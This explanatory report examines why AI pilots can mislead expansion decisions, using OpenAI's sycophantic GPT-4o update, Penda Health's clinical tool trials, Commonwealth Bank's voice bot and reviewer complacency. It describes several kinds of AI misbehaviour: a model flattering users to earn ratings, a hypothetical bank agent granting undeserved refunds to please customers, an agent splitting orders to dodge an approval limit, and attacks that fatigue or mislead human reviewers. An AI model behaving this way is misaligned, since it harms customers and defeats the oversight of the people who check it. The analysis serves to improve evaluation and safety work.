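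## Whether the pilot measures the harm that matters

A pilot at typical branches can still mislead the bank if its records miss the harm, so the argument for expansion needs a fourth premise. The bank can count serious failures, such as advice that costs a customer a lot of money, only if somebody notices and reports them. It will probably watch complaints, customer ratings and the share of conversations that end without a transfer to an employee. These are surrogate measures, which people record instead of the outcome that matters because they are easy to observe.

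Let s be the probability that a serious failure has shown up in the bank's records by the time it decides on the rollout. If the true failure rate is p, the bank records failures at a rate of p × s. The rule of three then limits p × s, rather than p, to about 3/n, so the upper bound on the failure rate becomes

p ≈ 3/(n × s)

The earlier calculations assumed that s was 1. If only one serious failure in ten leads to a complaint, the bound rises from 1,500 serious failures a year to 15,000. If customers never find out about some kind of failure, s is zero for that kind of failure, and a record without complaints puts no bound on how often it happens.

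Surrogates can mislead in ways besides missing cases. Sometimes the fault itself improves the score, as when customers give high ratings to an agent that tells them what they want to hear. A measure may also cover only an early step, such as the quality of advice, and not what happens to the person who receives it. And managers may read a measure before the harm has had time to appear. These problems have been documented in a chatbot, a clinical decision aid and a bank's telephone system respectively, though none of those systems was an autonomous agent.

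### An update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Its replies tended to please users even when that did them no good. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the replies flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o could only talk to people, so any harm depended on what they believed or did afterwards.

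The fault came partly from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to the model's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

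Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests it on fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Its safety tests focus mostly on direct harm that a malicious user could do, but also cover high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Experienced employees also talk with the model at length. Finally, OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use.

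In April, the results of the fixed tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related issues such as emotional reliance. OpenAI relied on the good results despite the testers' unease.

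By Sunday 27 April, after two days of monitoring, OpenAI had recognized that this was a mistake. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began a rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

#### Why a larger test would not have helped

Suppose users preferred the new version in 52% of paired comparisons. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, so the two-point margin over an even split could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 comparisons, the standard error falls to 0.16 points, and the same margin is more than 12 standard errors. The larger test would make a weak argument for release look overwhelming.

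The trouble is that the lead has two parts:

lead = effect of usefulness + effect of flattery

A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the total score but no information about what contributed to it. If the new version loses one point because it is less useful and gains three because it flatters people, its true lead is two points. Testing it on every user in the world would confirm that lead even though the new version is worse.

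The A/B test was also not independent of the training. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one of the reward signals and as one of the measures of the result. A model trained to earn good ratings will probably earn them in a test, whether or not it has become more helpful. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

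OpenAI discovered the problem through wider use, partly from user feedback. The wider release probably helped because people described what was wrong, not because OpenAI had more ratings to add up. A larger A/B test would have had the same benefit only if somebody had read the model's replies or the users' comments on them.

A small test with a suitable measure could have been enough. OpenAI could have given both versions the same messages from users who state a mistaken belief, and counted how often each version agreed with the belief. If the old version agreed 10% of the time and the new one 20%, a test with about 200 messages for each version would have had an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

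It is harder to say how much weight the testers' unease deserved. OpenAI concluded that it should have paid closer attention, but did not say in its account how often testers had similar misgivings about updates that turned out well. If such misgivings are common, blocking every update that raises them would delay many good ones. But a vague misgiving is at least a reason to look for a measure that would confirm or dispel it, which is a much less drastic step than cancelling a release.

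OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests, and describe the known limitations of even small updates. In some cases it planned to add an opt-in early test phase. Volunteers could report faults in their own words, though they may not be typical users. In the deployment simulations it later tested, OpenAI graded replies on whether they encouraged delusions, among other things, which measures the harm much more directly than a thumbs-up does.

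Ratings may be an even worse guide for an agent, because it can please people with actions as well as words. If the bank's agent refunds fees that customers owe, its ratings will go up. Customers will not complain about those refunds, so the bank would have to check its accounts to find them.

### One tool, three evaluations

Penda Health's 16 clinics in and around Nairobi rely on clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine and often no senior colleague to consult. Penda's tool, AI Consult, passes their notes to a language model, which comments on possible mistakes. Penda and its research partners evaluated the tool three times, starting with the quality of its advice and ending with what happened to patients. Clinicians made every decision in all three evaluations.

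| Evaluation | Cases | Main measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of version 1, 2024 | 100 visits | Quality of the tool's advice | 85 replies rated above neutral, none harmful |
| Study of version 2, January to April 2025 | 39,849 visits, with a sample of 5,666 rated | Clinicians' errors, judged from written records | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors |
| Randomised trial of version 2, April to July 2025 | 9,347 patients | Treatment failure within 14 days | 2.2% with the tool, 2.0% without; adjusted odds ratio 0.77 |

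#### The audit

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the first two evaluations. In version 1, a clinician clicked a button to ask for feedback. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 random cases and scored the model's replies from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). The replies scored 5 in 64 cases, 4 in 21 and 3 in 14. The team could not assess the remaining case because the notes were too sparse.

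None of the 99 audited replies was harmful, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. A panel of doctors later graded 1,000 of version 2's most serious alerts. It judged 1.1% unsafe and inappropriate, and another 3.1% somewhat so. If version 1 had also given unsafe advice 1.1% of the time, the audit would have had a 33% chance of finding none. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the panel examined a different version and only its most serious alerts.

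The audit also gave little evidence about whether the tool benefited patients. Clinicians used version 1 in only about 60% of visits, and they often ignored advice that was correct and practical. Advice that scores well in an audit can still make little difference to patients if nobody acts on it. Nevertheless, the audit helped persuade Penda's leaders to try the tool more widely.

#### The study of clinicians' errors

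Version 2 checks the notes automatically as the clinician writes. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one for a moderate concern, and a red alert that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Penda gave it to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Doctors who did not know which clinicians had the tool then rated the records of 5,666 visits.

In the main period of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. They also made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history and 10% fewer in ordering tests. Penda was coaching them to act on the alerts at the time, so the results reflect the coaching as well as the software.

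The doctors rated written records and never saw the patients. If a clinician asked the right questions but did not write down the answers, a rater could easily have counted an error. By the end of the study, the median note was about 600 characters long in the AI group and 490 in the other group, so some of the improvement may have been in the writing rather than the care. The raters also often disagreed. Agreement between two doctors who judged the same record was between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. If this disagreement was random, it would have tended to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

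Korom and colleagues also had language models rate the records. The AI group made 19 to 22% fewer treatment errors by the models' ratings and 13% fewer by the doctors'. The researchers suggest that Goodhart's law may explain the larger effect in the models' ratings. AI Consult uses a language model to judge notes, so clinicians with the tool may have learned to write notes that such models rate highly.

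Penda's managers tracked a simpler measure, the share of visits in which the tool's last alert was still red. It fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the other group, where the tool ran in shadow mode. Korom and colleagues compared the alerts with the doctors' ratings and found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red treatment alert, 54% that ended with yellow, and 34% that ended with green. For test ordering, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour. The alerts were therefore a useful surrogate for treatment errors but not for errors in ordering tests, which Penda could not have known without comparing them with the doctors' ratings.

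Patients' own reports were inconclusive. In routine calls after eight days, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda had no such data for about 60% of visits.

Another analysis gives a reason to distrust some measures that come from patients. Of the patients who received inappropriate medicines, 7.9% went on to seek care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think patients were responding to whether they got the medicine they felt they needed. A clinic that judged itself by how few patients went elsewhere could therefore improve its score by prescribing unnecessary drugs, much as GPT-4o earned good ratings with flattery.

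OpenAI paid for this study and took part in the analysis. The Gates Foundation funded the trial that followed. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice on the tool but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

#### The randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured what happened to patients. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at the 16 clinics to work with or without version 2. A case was a treatment failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Doctors who did not know whether the clinician had used the tool decided which cases met this definition.

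Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the tool group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). The odds of an event are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not, and an odds ratio below 1 here favours the tool. The raw ratio is

(102 / 4,591) ÷ (94 / 4,560) ≈ 1.08

After adjustment for clinics and clinicians, the ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The tool looks slightly worse in the raw figures and better in the adjusted ones, but neither difference is statistically significant.

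The likely reason is that the two groups drew their patients from different clinics. The Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the tool group's patients but only 9% of the control group's, while the Pipeline clinic supplied 2% and 13%. If clinics with many patients in the tool group had more failures for other reasons, such as sicker patients, the raw comparison would wrongly count that against the tool. An example with two invented clinics shows how the direction can reverse:

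| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 96 of 4,000 (2.4%) | 48 of 1,600 (3.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) | 51 of 3,400 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 108 of 5,000 (2.2%) | 99 of 5,000 (2.0%) |

The tool reduces failures by a fifth at each clinic, yet the tool group has more failures overall because most of its patients went to the clinic with the higher failure rate. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

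Agweyu and colleagues do not give failure rates for each clinic, so this explanation is an inference. Differences between individual clinicians may also have contributed. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits the explanation, but the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average, so the 14 estimates are not independent evidence for it.

Public accounts of the trial used different figures. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR, described a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* gave the raw rates of 2.2% and 2.0%. Someone who read only one of these accounts could easily misjudge how the groups compared.

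#### What the trial could detect

Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Their confidence interval just excludes an effect that large, since its lower end is an odds ratio of 0.55, or 45% lower odds. The tool therefore probably does not halve treatment failure. But the interval is compatible with a considerable benefit, no benefit, or a slight increase in failures. The adjusted results correspond to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

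The earlier study suggests that halving was unrealistic. It found that the tool averted a treatment error in one of every 13.9 visits where it was used, or 7.2 per 100. If that was a 13% reduction, about 57% of visits without the tool must have contained a treatment error by the raters' standard. Yet only 2% of the trial's control patients had a treatment failure, so most such errors cannot have led to one within 14 days.

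If every treatment failure came from a visit with a treatment error, and the errors the tool prevented were as dangerous as the rest, a 13% fall in errors would produce a 13% fall in failures, from 2.0% to about 1.75%. With the allowance for clustering that the researchers used in planning, a trial of this size would detect that fall only about 11% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 139,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, gave the same number in the report that Michigan Public carried, but did not specify the effect size he had in mind. The tool might reduce failures by more than 13% if its red alerts prevent the most dangerous errors, or by less if many failures have nothing to do with errors.

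There were 14 deaths or hospitalisations in the trial's tool group and 17 in its control group, and reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe, but warn that their trial was too small to detect rare severe harms and did not establish that care with the tool was as safe as care without it.

#### From better advice to healthier patients

Clinicians fully followed the tool's advice in 19.5% of the 1,000 red alerts that the panel reviewed, partly followed it in 57.3%, and did not follow it at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their choice justified in only 28.4% of cases. Many patients would also have recovered whatever the clinician did. Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, pointed out in the University of Birmingham's announcement that much of primary care deals with conditions that clear up by themselves. For other conditions, 14 days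 is too short to show the benefit of better care. Better treatment of high blood pressure, for instance, may prevent a stroke many years later.

The trial's intermediate measures did not agree with each other. The panel was more likely to judge the treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool (adjusted odds ratio 1.71). But among patients with a fever, 42% in the tool group received correct antibiotic treatment, compared with 46% in the control group, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers also found no improvement in the diagnosis or treatment of high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they do not refute the panel's ratings. Still, a manager who looked only at the ratings would have been much more confident in the tool than one who looked only at prescriptions.

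The trial tested the tool only with clinicians, who could reject its advice, safe or unsafe, before it reached a patient. The results are therefore weak evidence of how safe the same model would be if it prescribed medicines itself. Agweyu and colleagues note that newer models would probably reason better than GPT-4o. A better model might benefit patients more, but researchers would still need an outcome common enough to measure.

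Trials of medical AI seldom use such an outcome as their main measure. Topol, in *When medical AI is lifesaving*, counted 88 published randomised trials of medical AI. Most measured intermediate results, such as the detection of a polyp, and none used deaths as the primary measure. Topol then described a new trial that did, in which researchers randomly assigned nearly 16,000 patients at two hospitals in Taiwan either to a doctor who received AI alerts about their electrocardiograms or to usual care. Deaths from any cause within 90 days were 17% lower with the alerts, a statistically significant difference. This too was a decision aid, but its patients were in hospital, where death is much more common than in primary care. A pilot may therefore measure the real outcome if its owner chooses a setting where that outcome is common, although the result may not apply where it is rare.

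### A few weeks of calls at Commonwealth Bank

Commonwealth Bank used early results from an AI system to decide how many employees it needed. Its voice bot answered incoming calls, found out what callers wanted and passed them to a suitable specialist when necessary. iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles* reports that the bot went live in June 2025, according to the Finance Sector Union. By late July the bank had decided that it no longer needed 45 customer service roles. The bank made the same kind of inference as an organisation that expands after a short trial, although this was not strictly a pilot because the bot was already in ordinary use.

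The bank told iTnews in July that the technology made it easier and faster for customers to get help, and that automating simple queries let employees concentrate on complex ones. ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked* reports that the bank justified the cuts by saying the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots* also attributes this figure to the bank, but takes it from a union statement.

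The Finance Sector Union gave a very different account. Its *Voice bot to replace CBA jobs* had described the 45 roles as part of a round of cuts that affected 90. In *WIN*, an August notice to members, the union said that calls had in fact been increasing, and that the bank had offered overtime and told team leaders to answer phones. The union also said it had taken the matter to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank would not be open about call volumes.

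On 21 August the bank reversed the cuts. In a statement quoted in *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025), the bank said that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. It apologised to the employees and let them choose whether to stay, move to another role in the bank or leave. The bank confirmed the error in the same words to Information Age, an Australian technology magazine.

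That statement does not mention call volumes. The union said managers had admitted they had not properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for several months. HR Leader, a trade publication, wrote that the bank had reportedly had to admit that the claimed reduction was not real, but the bank's statement contains no such admission.

#### How both accounts could be true

The bank and the union may have been talking about different quantities. In an invented example, employees took 50,000 calls a week before the bot arrived. Demand then rose to 54,000 and the bot handled 2,000, which left 52,000 for employees. The bank would be right that employees took 2,000 fewer calls a week than they would have without the bot, and the union would be right that its members were taking more calls than before. The bank's need for staff depends on how many calls remain, not on how many the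 bot saves. Outsiders cannot check either account without the bank's weekly figures.

The claimed reduction of 2,000 calls a week was also small for a decision of this kind. Spread over the 45 roles, it is about nine calls per employee per working day, which seems too few to fill a day unless the calls were very long or the employees had other duties. Information Age put the bank's contact-centre staff at 2,400, so the reduction across all of them would be less than one call per person per week. Ordinary weekly variation could easily hide a change that small, or look like one.

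Counting calls also means counting a forgotten password and a disputed mortgage payment as equal amounts of work. If the bot handled mostly simple queries, as the bank intended, the average remaining call would be longer. The bot saves about 67 hours of work a week if 2,000 calls last two minutes each, and about 267 hours if they last eight.

With only a few weeks of data, the bank could not separate the bot's effect from a seasonal change or a longer trend in demand. It could have kept the jobs until it had several more months of call data, or sent a random share of callers straight to employees for comparison. Waiting would have cost it some wages, but cutting the jobs too early led to a public dispute and an apology, and 45 people spent several weeks expecting to lose their jobs.

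After the reversal, the bank continued to use AI and cut jobs. It later said on its website (CommBank) that callers learn when they are dealing with AI and can choose another channel. In April 2026, Bloomberg (2026) reported that the bank was making further cuts after an earlier round of about 300 roles. The new cuts included 43 roles at its subsidiary Bankwest, with automation directly affecting six positions. The Queenslander's *Bank bosses face inquiry over AI and offshore job cuts* (2026) reported that by November the bank was on course to have cut 1,000 jobs by the end of the year, and that a parliamentary committee was about to question the heads of Australia's four largest banks about AI and offshoring. None of these reports attributes the later cuts to the voice bot.

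#### Waiting for harm to appear

Commonwealth Bank's mistake came to light within weeks because its employees could see that the phones were still ringing. The invented bank's customers may need much longer to notice bad financial advice. Suppose that they take 200 days on average, with delays that follow an exponential distribution, and complain as soon as they notice. If the pilot's conversations are spread evenly over T days and the average delay is μ days, the share of failures that customers have noticed by the last day is

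s = 1 − (μ/T) × (1 − e^(−T/μ))

With T = 40 and μ = 200, s is about 9%. A pilot without complaints would then be consistent with up to about 16,000 such failures a year in the rollout, instead of 1,500. If the bank ended the pilot and waited another 180 days before deciding, s would rise to 63% and the bound would fall to about 2,400. Waiting would improve the evidence without exposing more customers to the agent, but it would also delay any benefits from it.

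The bank can find some failures without waiting for customers to notice them. A pensions adviser could read all 200 of the pilot's pension conversations in a week or two and count the replies that would probably cost somebody money. That count would still be a surrogate, like the doctors' ratings of Penda's records, and the adviser might miss a mistake or misjudge its cost. But it would cover customers who never complain because they don't realise they received bad advice.

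## Conditions that end with the pilot and effects that begin at scale

Even if the bank's records captured every harm, they would describe an agent working under the pilot's conditions. The fifth premise is that the system, its supervision and its surroundings will stay the same in the rollout. But close review and on-call engineering support usually end with the pilot, and some dangers, such as criminals who want access to millions of accounts, may not appear until the rollout.

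### Errors that reviewers correct

Five employees can read and correct all 500 of the pilot's daily conversations, but in the rollout the same five could read only 1.8% of about 27,400. Let d be the share of conversations in which the agent would cause a serious failure if nobody intervened, r the share that employees review, and c the share of failures they catch in the conversations they review. The failure rate that customers experience is then

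p = d × (1 − r × c)

In the pilot, reviewers check every output (r = 1). If they catch 90% of serious failures, only a tenth reach customers. By the rule of three, a pilot in which no serious failures reach customers limits the rate of failures reaching them (p) to 0.00015, so it limits the rate before review (d) only to 0.0015. In the rollout, reviewers check just 1.8% of outputs (r = 0.018), so up to about 14,800 serious failures could reach the bank's customers each year, instead of the 1,500 implied by the pilot's limit on p.

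Suppose that during the pilot, the reviewers rewrote ten of the agent's replies that would have caused serious failures. The head of customer service could truthfully report that no customer had come to harm, but the agent would have made one serious error in every 2,000 conversations. At that rate, about 4,900 serious errors a year would get past the reviewers in the rollout.

The five employees could read every pension conversation instead of a random 1.8% of all conversations. Pension conversations made up 1% of the pilot, which would be about 274 a day in the rollout, so the reviewers would still have time for 226 others. This would protect customers where bad advice costs them most, as long as the bank's software recognises pension conversations and the reviewers stay alert.

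### How scrutiny declines

People tend to check a reliable system less carefully as they get used to it, which researchers call automation complacency. Reviewers of a good agent also get little practice in finding errors. If the agent makes one serious error in 20,000 conversations, an employee who reads 100 a day will see one about every 200 working days. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) calls this the irony of automation: the more capable a system is, the harder it is for people to intervene reliably when it fails.

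Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers and Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask for permission before it runs a command. Partway through each session, Claude Code asked for permission to run a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the request came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more others. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so differences between testers may explain part of the decline. The testers were working in a test environment where a mistake would have no consequences for them, and Anthropic published the results to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check.

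In ordinary use, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone is not proof of carelessness. But users reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval. They may prefer a different plan, but they may also examine a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix the defect, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

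Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the previous task, but only 1 of 11 when it had completed a task correctly since the visible failure. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and on average participants did about as well before seeing a visible failure as afterwards. Still, the result suggests that a pilot could mislead, because visible faults in its first weeks may keep reviewers alert, and reviewers may relax once the developers have repaired those faults. Feedback may help, since participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first half of the study and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions did. Practice could also explain that improvement.

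Experts rely on decision aids in a similar way. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it measured how much the radiologists relied on the advice, but not how their reliance grew.

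A decline in scrutiny matters most where review worked well at first. If the bank's reviewers caught 90% of errors during the pilot and 60% a year later, four times as many errors would get past them in the conversations they read. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that such a decline can be under way, unnoticed, long before a failure gets through. The bank could measure the decline by occasionally inserting replies with known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch.

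However, less frequent approval does not always mean less oversight. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes another Anthropic study, which found that experienced users let the agent work longer without approving each step but also interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual. The bank's employees could interrupt their agent in this way only if they could see its work while it was talking to customers.

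### Keen staff, engineers on call and novelty

Economists have studied similar problems in social programmes. Al-Ubaydli, List and Suskind (2017) noted in *What Can We Learn from Experiments?* that effects found in small studies often shrink substantially at larger scale. In *The Science of Using Science* (2019), they attribute part of the problem to staff. A university's trial is often run by capable graduate students who believe in the project and work for little pay. A government that expands the programme has to pay more for equally good staff or accept worse ones. After a trial in Tennessee found that smaller classes helped pupils, California reduced class sizes statewide. It had to hire many teachers without experience or full certification, and the benefits were much smaller than in Tennessee.

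The engineers who built a bank's customer service agent are probably watching it during the pilot, but they may have moved to another project by the rollout. If the agent's connection to the card system fails during the pilot and it tells customers that it has blocked cards when it has not, the engineers may repair the fault within an hour, after about 20 conversations. If the same repair takes eight hours in the rollout, about 9,100 conversations will take place before it is finished, although only those about lost cards will do harm.

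People also behave differently when something is new. Curious customers may ask the agent playful questions they would never ask an employee, making the pilot's conversations less typical. Employees may take extra care because their managers are watching. These effects can make an agent look better or worse than it will later, and 40 days may not be enough for them to wear off. The bank could compare the pilot's first 20 days with its last 20. If the rate of corrections or transfers to staff is still changing at the end, the pilot has not yet shown what normal use will be like.

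### Effects that depend on how many people use the system

Al-Ubaydli and colleagues describe the general problem with a model. Leaving aside differences between individuals, they write a programme's direct effect on each person as

f(w(n), b(n), q(e, n)) × T

where n is the number of people in the programme and T is an effect common to all of them. The function f raises or lowers that effect according to three quantities that depend on n. The first, w, stands for effects that participants have on each other, as when a telephone becomes more useful because more people own one. Effects on people in the comparison group enter through b. In one preschool trial, children in the comparison group did better if many of their neighbours were in the programme, so the trial underestimated the benefit. Finally, q is the quality with which staff run the programme. It depends on their effort, e, and tends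 to fall as the programme grows.

A small trial measures f only at a small n. A longer trial of the same size would measure that value more precisely, but would not measure f at a larger n. The bank's pilot estimates the agent's failure rate when it handles 500 conversations a day, which may differ from the rate at 27,400. Randomly assigning customers to the agent or to an employee would not solve this, because both groups would be dealing with a bank where few people use the agent. Statisticians call this problem interference, meaning that what happens to one person depends on who else receives the treatment.

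Queues are a simple example. Suppose the agent passes 10% of its customers to an employee. In the pilot, these 50 people a day join a queue that the bank has staffed for all its customers. In the rollout there would be 2,740 a day, and the bank may by then have cut its staff to match. For a single employee whose calls arrive at random, the simplest queueing model gives an average wait of

u / (1 − u) × average length of a call

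where u is the share of the employee's time spent on calls. With five-minute calls, the average wait is 5 minutes if the employee is busy half the time and 45 minutes if busy 90% of the time. Larger teams have shorter waits, but these also rise steeply as spare time runs out. A customer whose card a thief is using could lose money in the queue even though the agent did exactly what it did in the pilot. If the bank kept all its staff, waits would instead become shorter than before.

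In the model, growth does not always make things worse. Larger programmes can be cheaper per person, and some effects cancel others. The paper recommends measuring the results again once a programme is running at scale, preferably with another experiment.

### The same error everywhere

Employees tend to make different mistakes, whereas every copy of an agent is likely to make the same one. Suppose the bank changes its deadline for disputing a payment, and 2% of conversations concern disputes. That is 10 conversations a day in the pilot and 548 in the rollout. If each employee has a 5% chance of misreading the announcement, they will misinform about 27 customers on an average day. An agent with the same 5% chance will probably misinform nobody, but if it misreads the announcement, it will misinform all 548. The expected number of misinformed customers is the same, but the worst day is 20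 times as bad. A pilot that ends before the announcement can't rule this out, even if no problems occurred during it.

A shared error is at least easier to notice and correct. If one misinformed customer in a hundred complained immediately, the bank would receive about five complaints a day during the rollout, compared with one every ten days during the pilot. One change to the agent's instructions would fix the problem everywhere, whereas fixing the same error among employees would mean retraining each of them.

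The bank might have a second AI model check the agent's replies. If the agent makes an error in 1% of its replies and the checker independently misses 1% of those errors, one reply in 10,000 will contain an undetected error. But if the checker has the same blind spots and misses half of the errors, one reply in 200 will. Reid and colleagues call this kind of weakness monoculture collapse. It is most likely when the agents share a base model, but models from different companies may also have overlapping training data. Agreement between two similar models is therefore weaker evidence that a reply is correct than agreement between two independent ones.

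### Users, attackers and other agents

Some customers will learn what they can get from the agent. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 reveals a phrase that gets it to refund a valid fee. The pilot has an 18% chance of including such a conversation. The rollout will include one about every four days, and a customer who posts the phrase online can share it with thousands of others. If each refund is within the agent's limit, the bank would notice the problem only by watching the total.

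Criminals have even more reason to wait for the rollout. If an attack costs $200,000 to develop and brings in $10 for each customer it reaches, it would lose money against a pilot with 15,000 customers but could earn about $50 million from a bank with 5 million. A pilot that nobody attacked is weak evidence that the agent would withstand an attack, so the bank needs to stage its own attacks. Attackers may also exploit tired reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear people down with approval requests or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries.

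Customers may also send their own agents. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) reported that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley had restricted or blocked outside AI agents because the banks found it hard to tell which actions customers had authorised. The banks acted after reports of agents gaining unauthorised access to customers' accounts. Few such agents might appear in a 40-day pilot, but they could become common later.

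An agent can also be more persistent than a person. If each request for an undeserved refund has a 0.5% chance of success, a customer who tries twice has about a 1% chance of getting one. A customer's agent that tries 500 times, rewording the request each time, has a 92% chance if the attempts are independent. The bank can limit the number of attempts, but it may not think to do so while all its customers are people.

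Agents that work well separately can cause trouble together. In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, one agent orders extra stock to avoid shortages while another delays orders to save cash. The first then splits its orders into smaller ones to avoid an approval limit. Reid and colleagues suggest running simulations with more and more agents to find the number at which the system's behaviour changes. This lets the bank study large numbers of agents without exposing real customers, though the simulated agents may not behave like the ones customers send.

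### When the agent itself changes

The agent may change between the pilot and the rollout, or soon afterwards. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for auditors and security specialists, told Daly that companies should reassess their controls whenever they update a model, connect a new tool, change a prompt or give an agent a broader mandate. But Dimitriadis would let the risk of each change determine how much checking it needs.

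How much of the pilot's evidence still applies depends on which failures the change could affect. Suppose the bank rewrites the agent's instructions to make it sound friendlier. If separate software still checks every customer's identity before opening an account, the evidence about account access remains almost as good. The evidence about financial advice is weaker, because a friendlier agent may be more reluctant to tell a customer a plan is unwise.

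A new model version could affect every reply. The bank could replay the pilot's messages with the new version and have people examine the replies that differ in substance. This would find some new errors, but like shadow mode, it would test only individual replies.

New permissions can turn a harmless fault into a serious one. Before raising the refund limit from $20 to $500, the bank should look for requests above $20 that its software blocked during the pilot. These would show what the agent would have done with a higher limit. Finding none would be less informative if the agent's instructions mentioned the limit.

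The risk from small changes also adds up. If the bank is 98% sure that each monthly update leaves the agent no less safe, and the updates are independent, after a year it can be only 78% sure that none of them made the agent less safe (0.98^12 ≈ 0.78). Changes can also interact, as they did in OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o. The bank could avoid new faults by keeping the version it tested for as long as the supplier supports it, but it would also miss repairs.

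### Robots and agents in hotels

The Henn na Hotel in Japan's Nagasaki prefecture opened in 2015, and Guinness World Records recognised it as the first robot hotel. It was not strictly a pilot, and its robots were much simpler than today's agents. Inquirer Technology's *Japan hotel fires 'annoying' robot staff and replaces them with humans* (2019) reported that the hotel's owner wanted to run the world's most efficient hotel and cope with a shortage of workers. By January 2019, the hotel had removed more than half of its 243 robots. The Wall Street Journal's *Robot Hotel Loses Love for Robots* (2019) reported that many of them had created work instead of reducing it.

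Best Practice AI, which collects examples of AI in business, gives further reasons from press reports. The humanoid and dinosaur robots at the front desks could not answer questions about local attractions or how to get to the airport. An employee had to stand by whenever a guest registered a passport. Luggage robots could not reach every room and broke down when they got wet. The Real Deal's *These weren't the droids they were looking for* (2019) recounted that Churi, the assistant in each room, mistook one guest's snoring for a request and kept waking him to ask him to repeat it.

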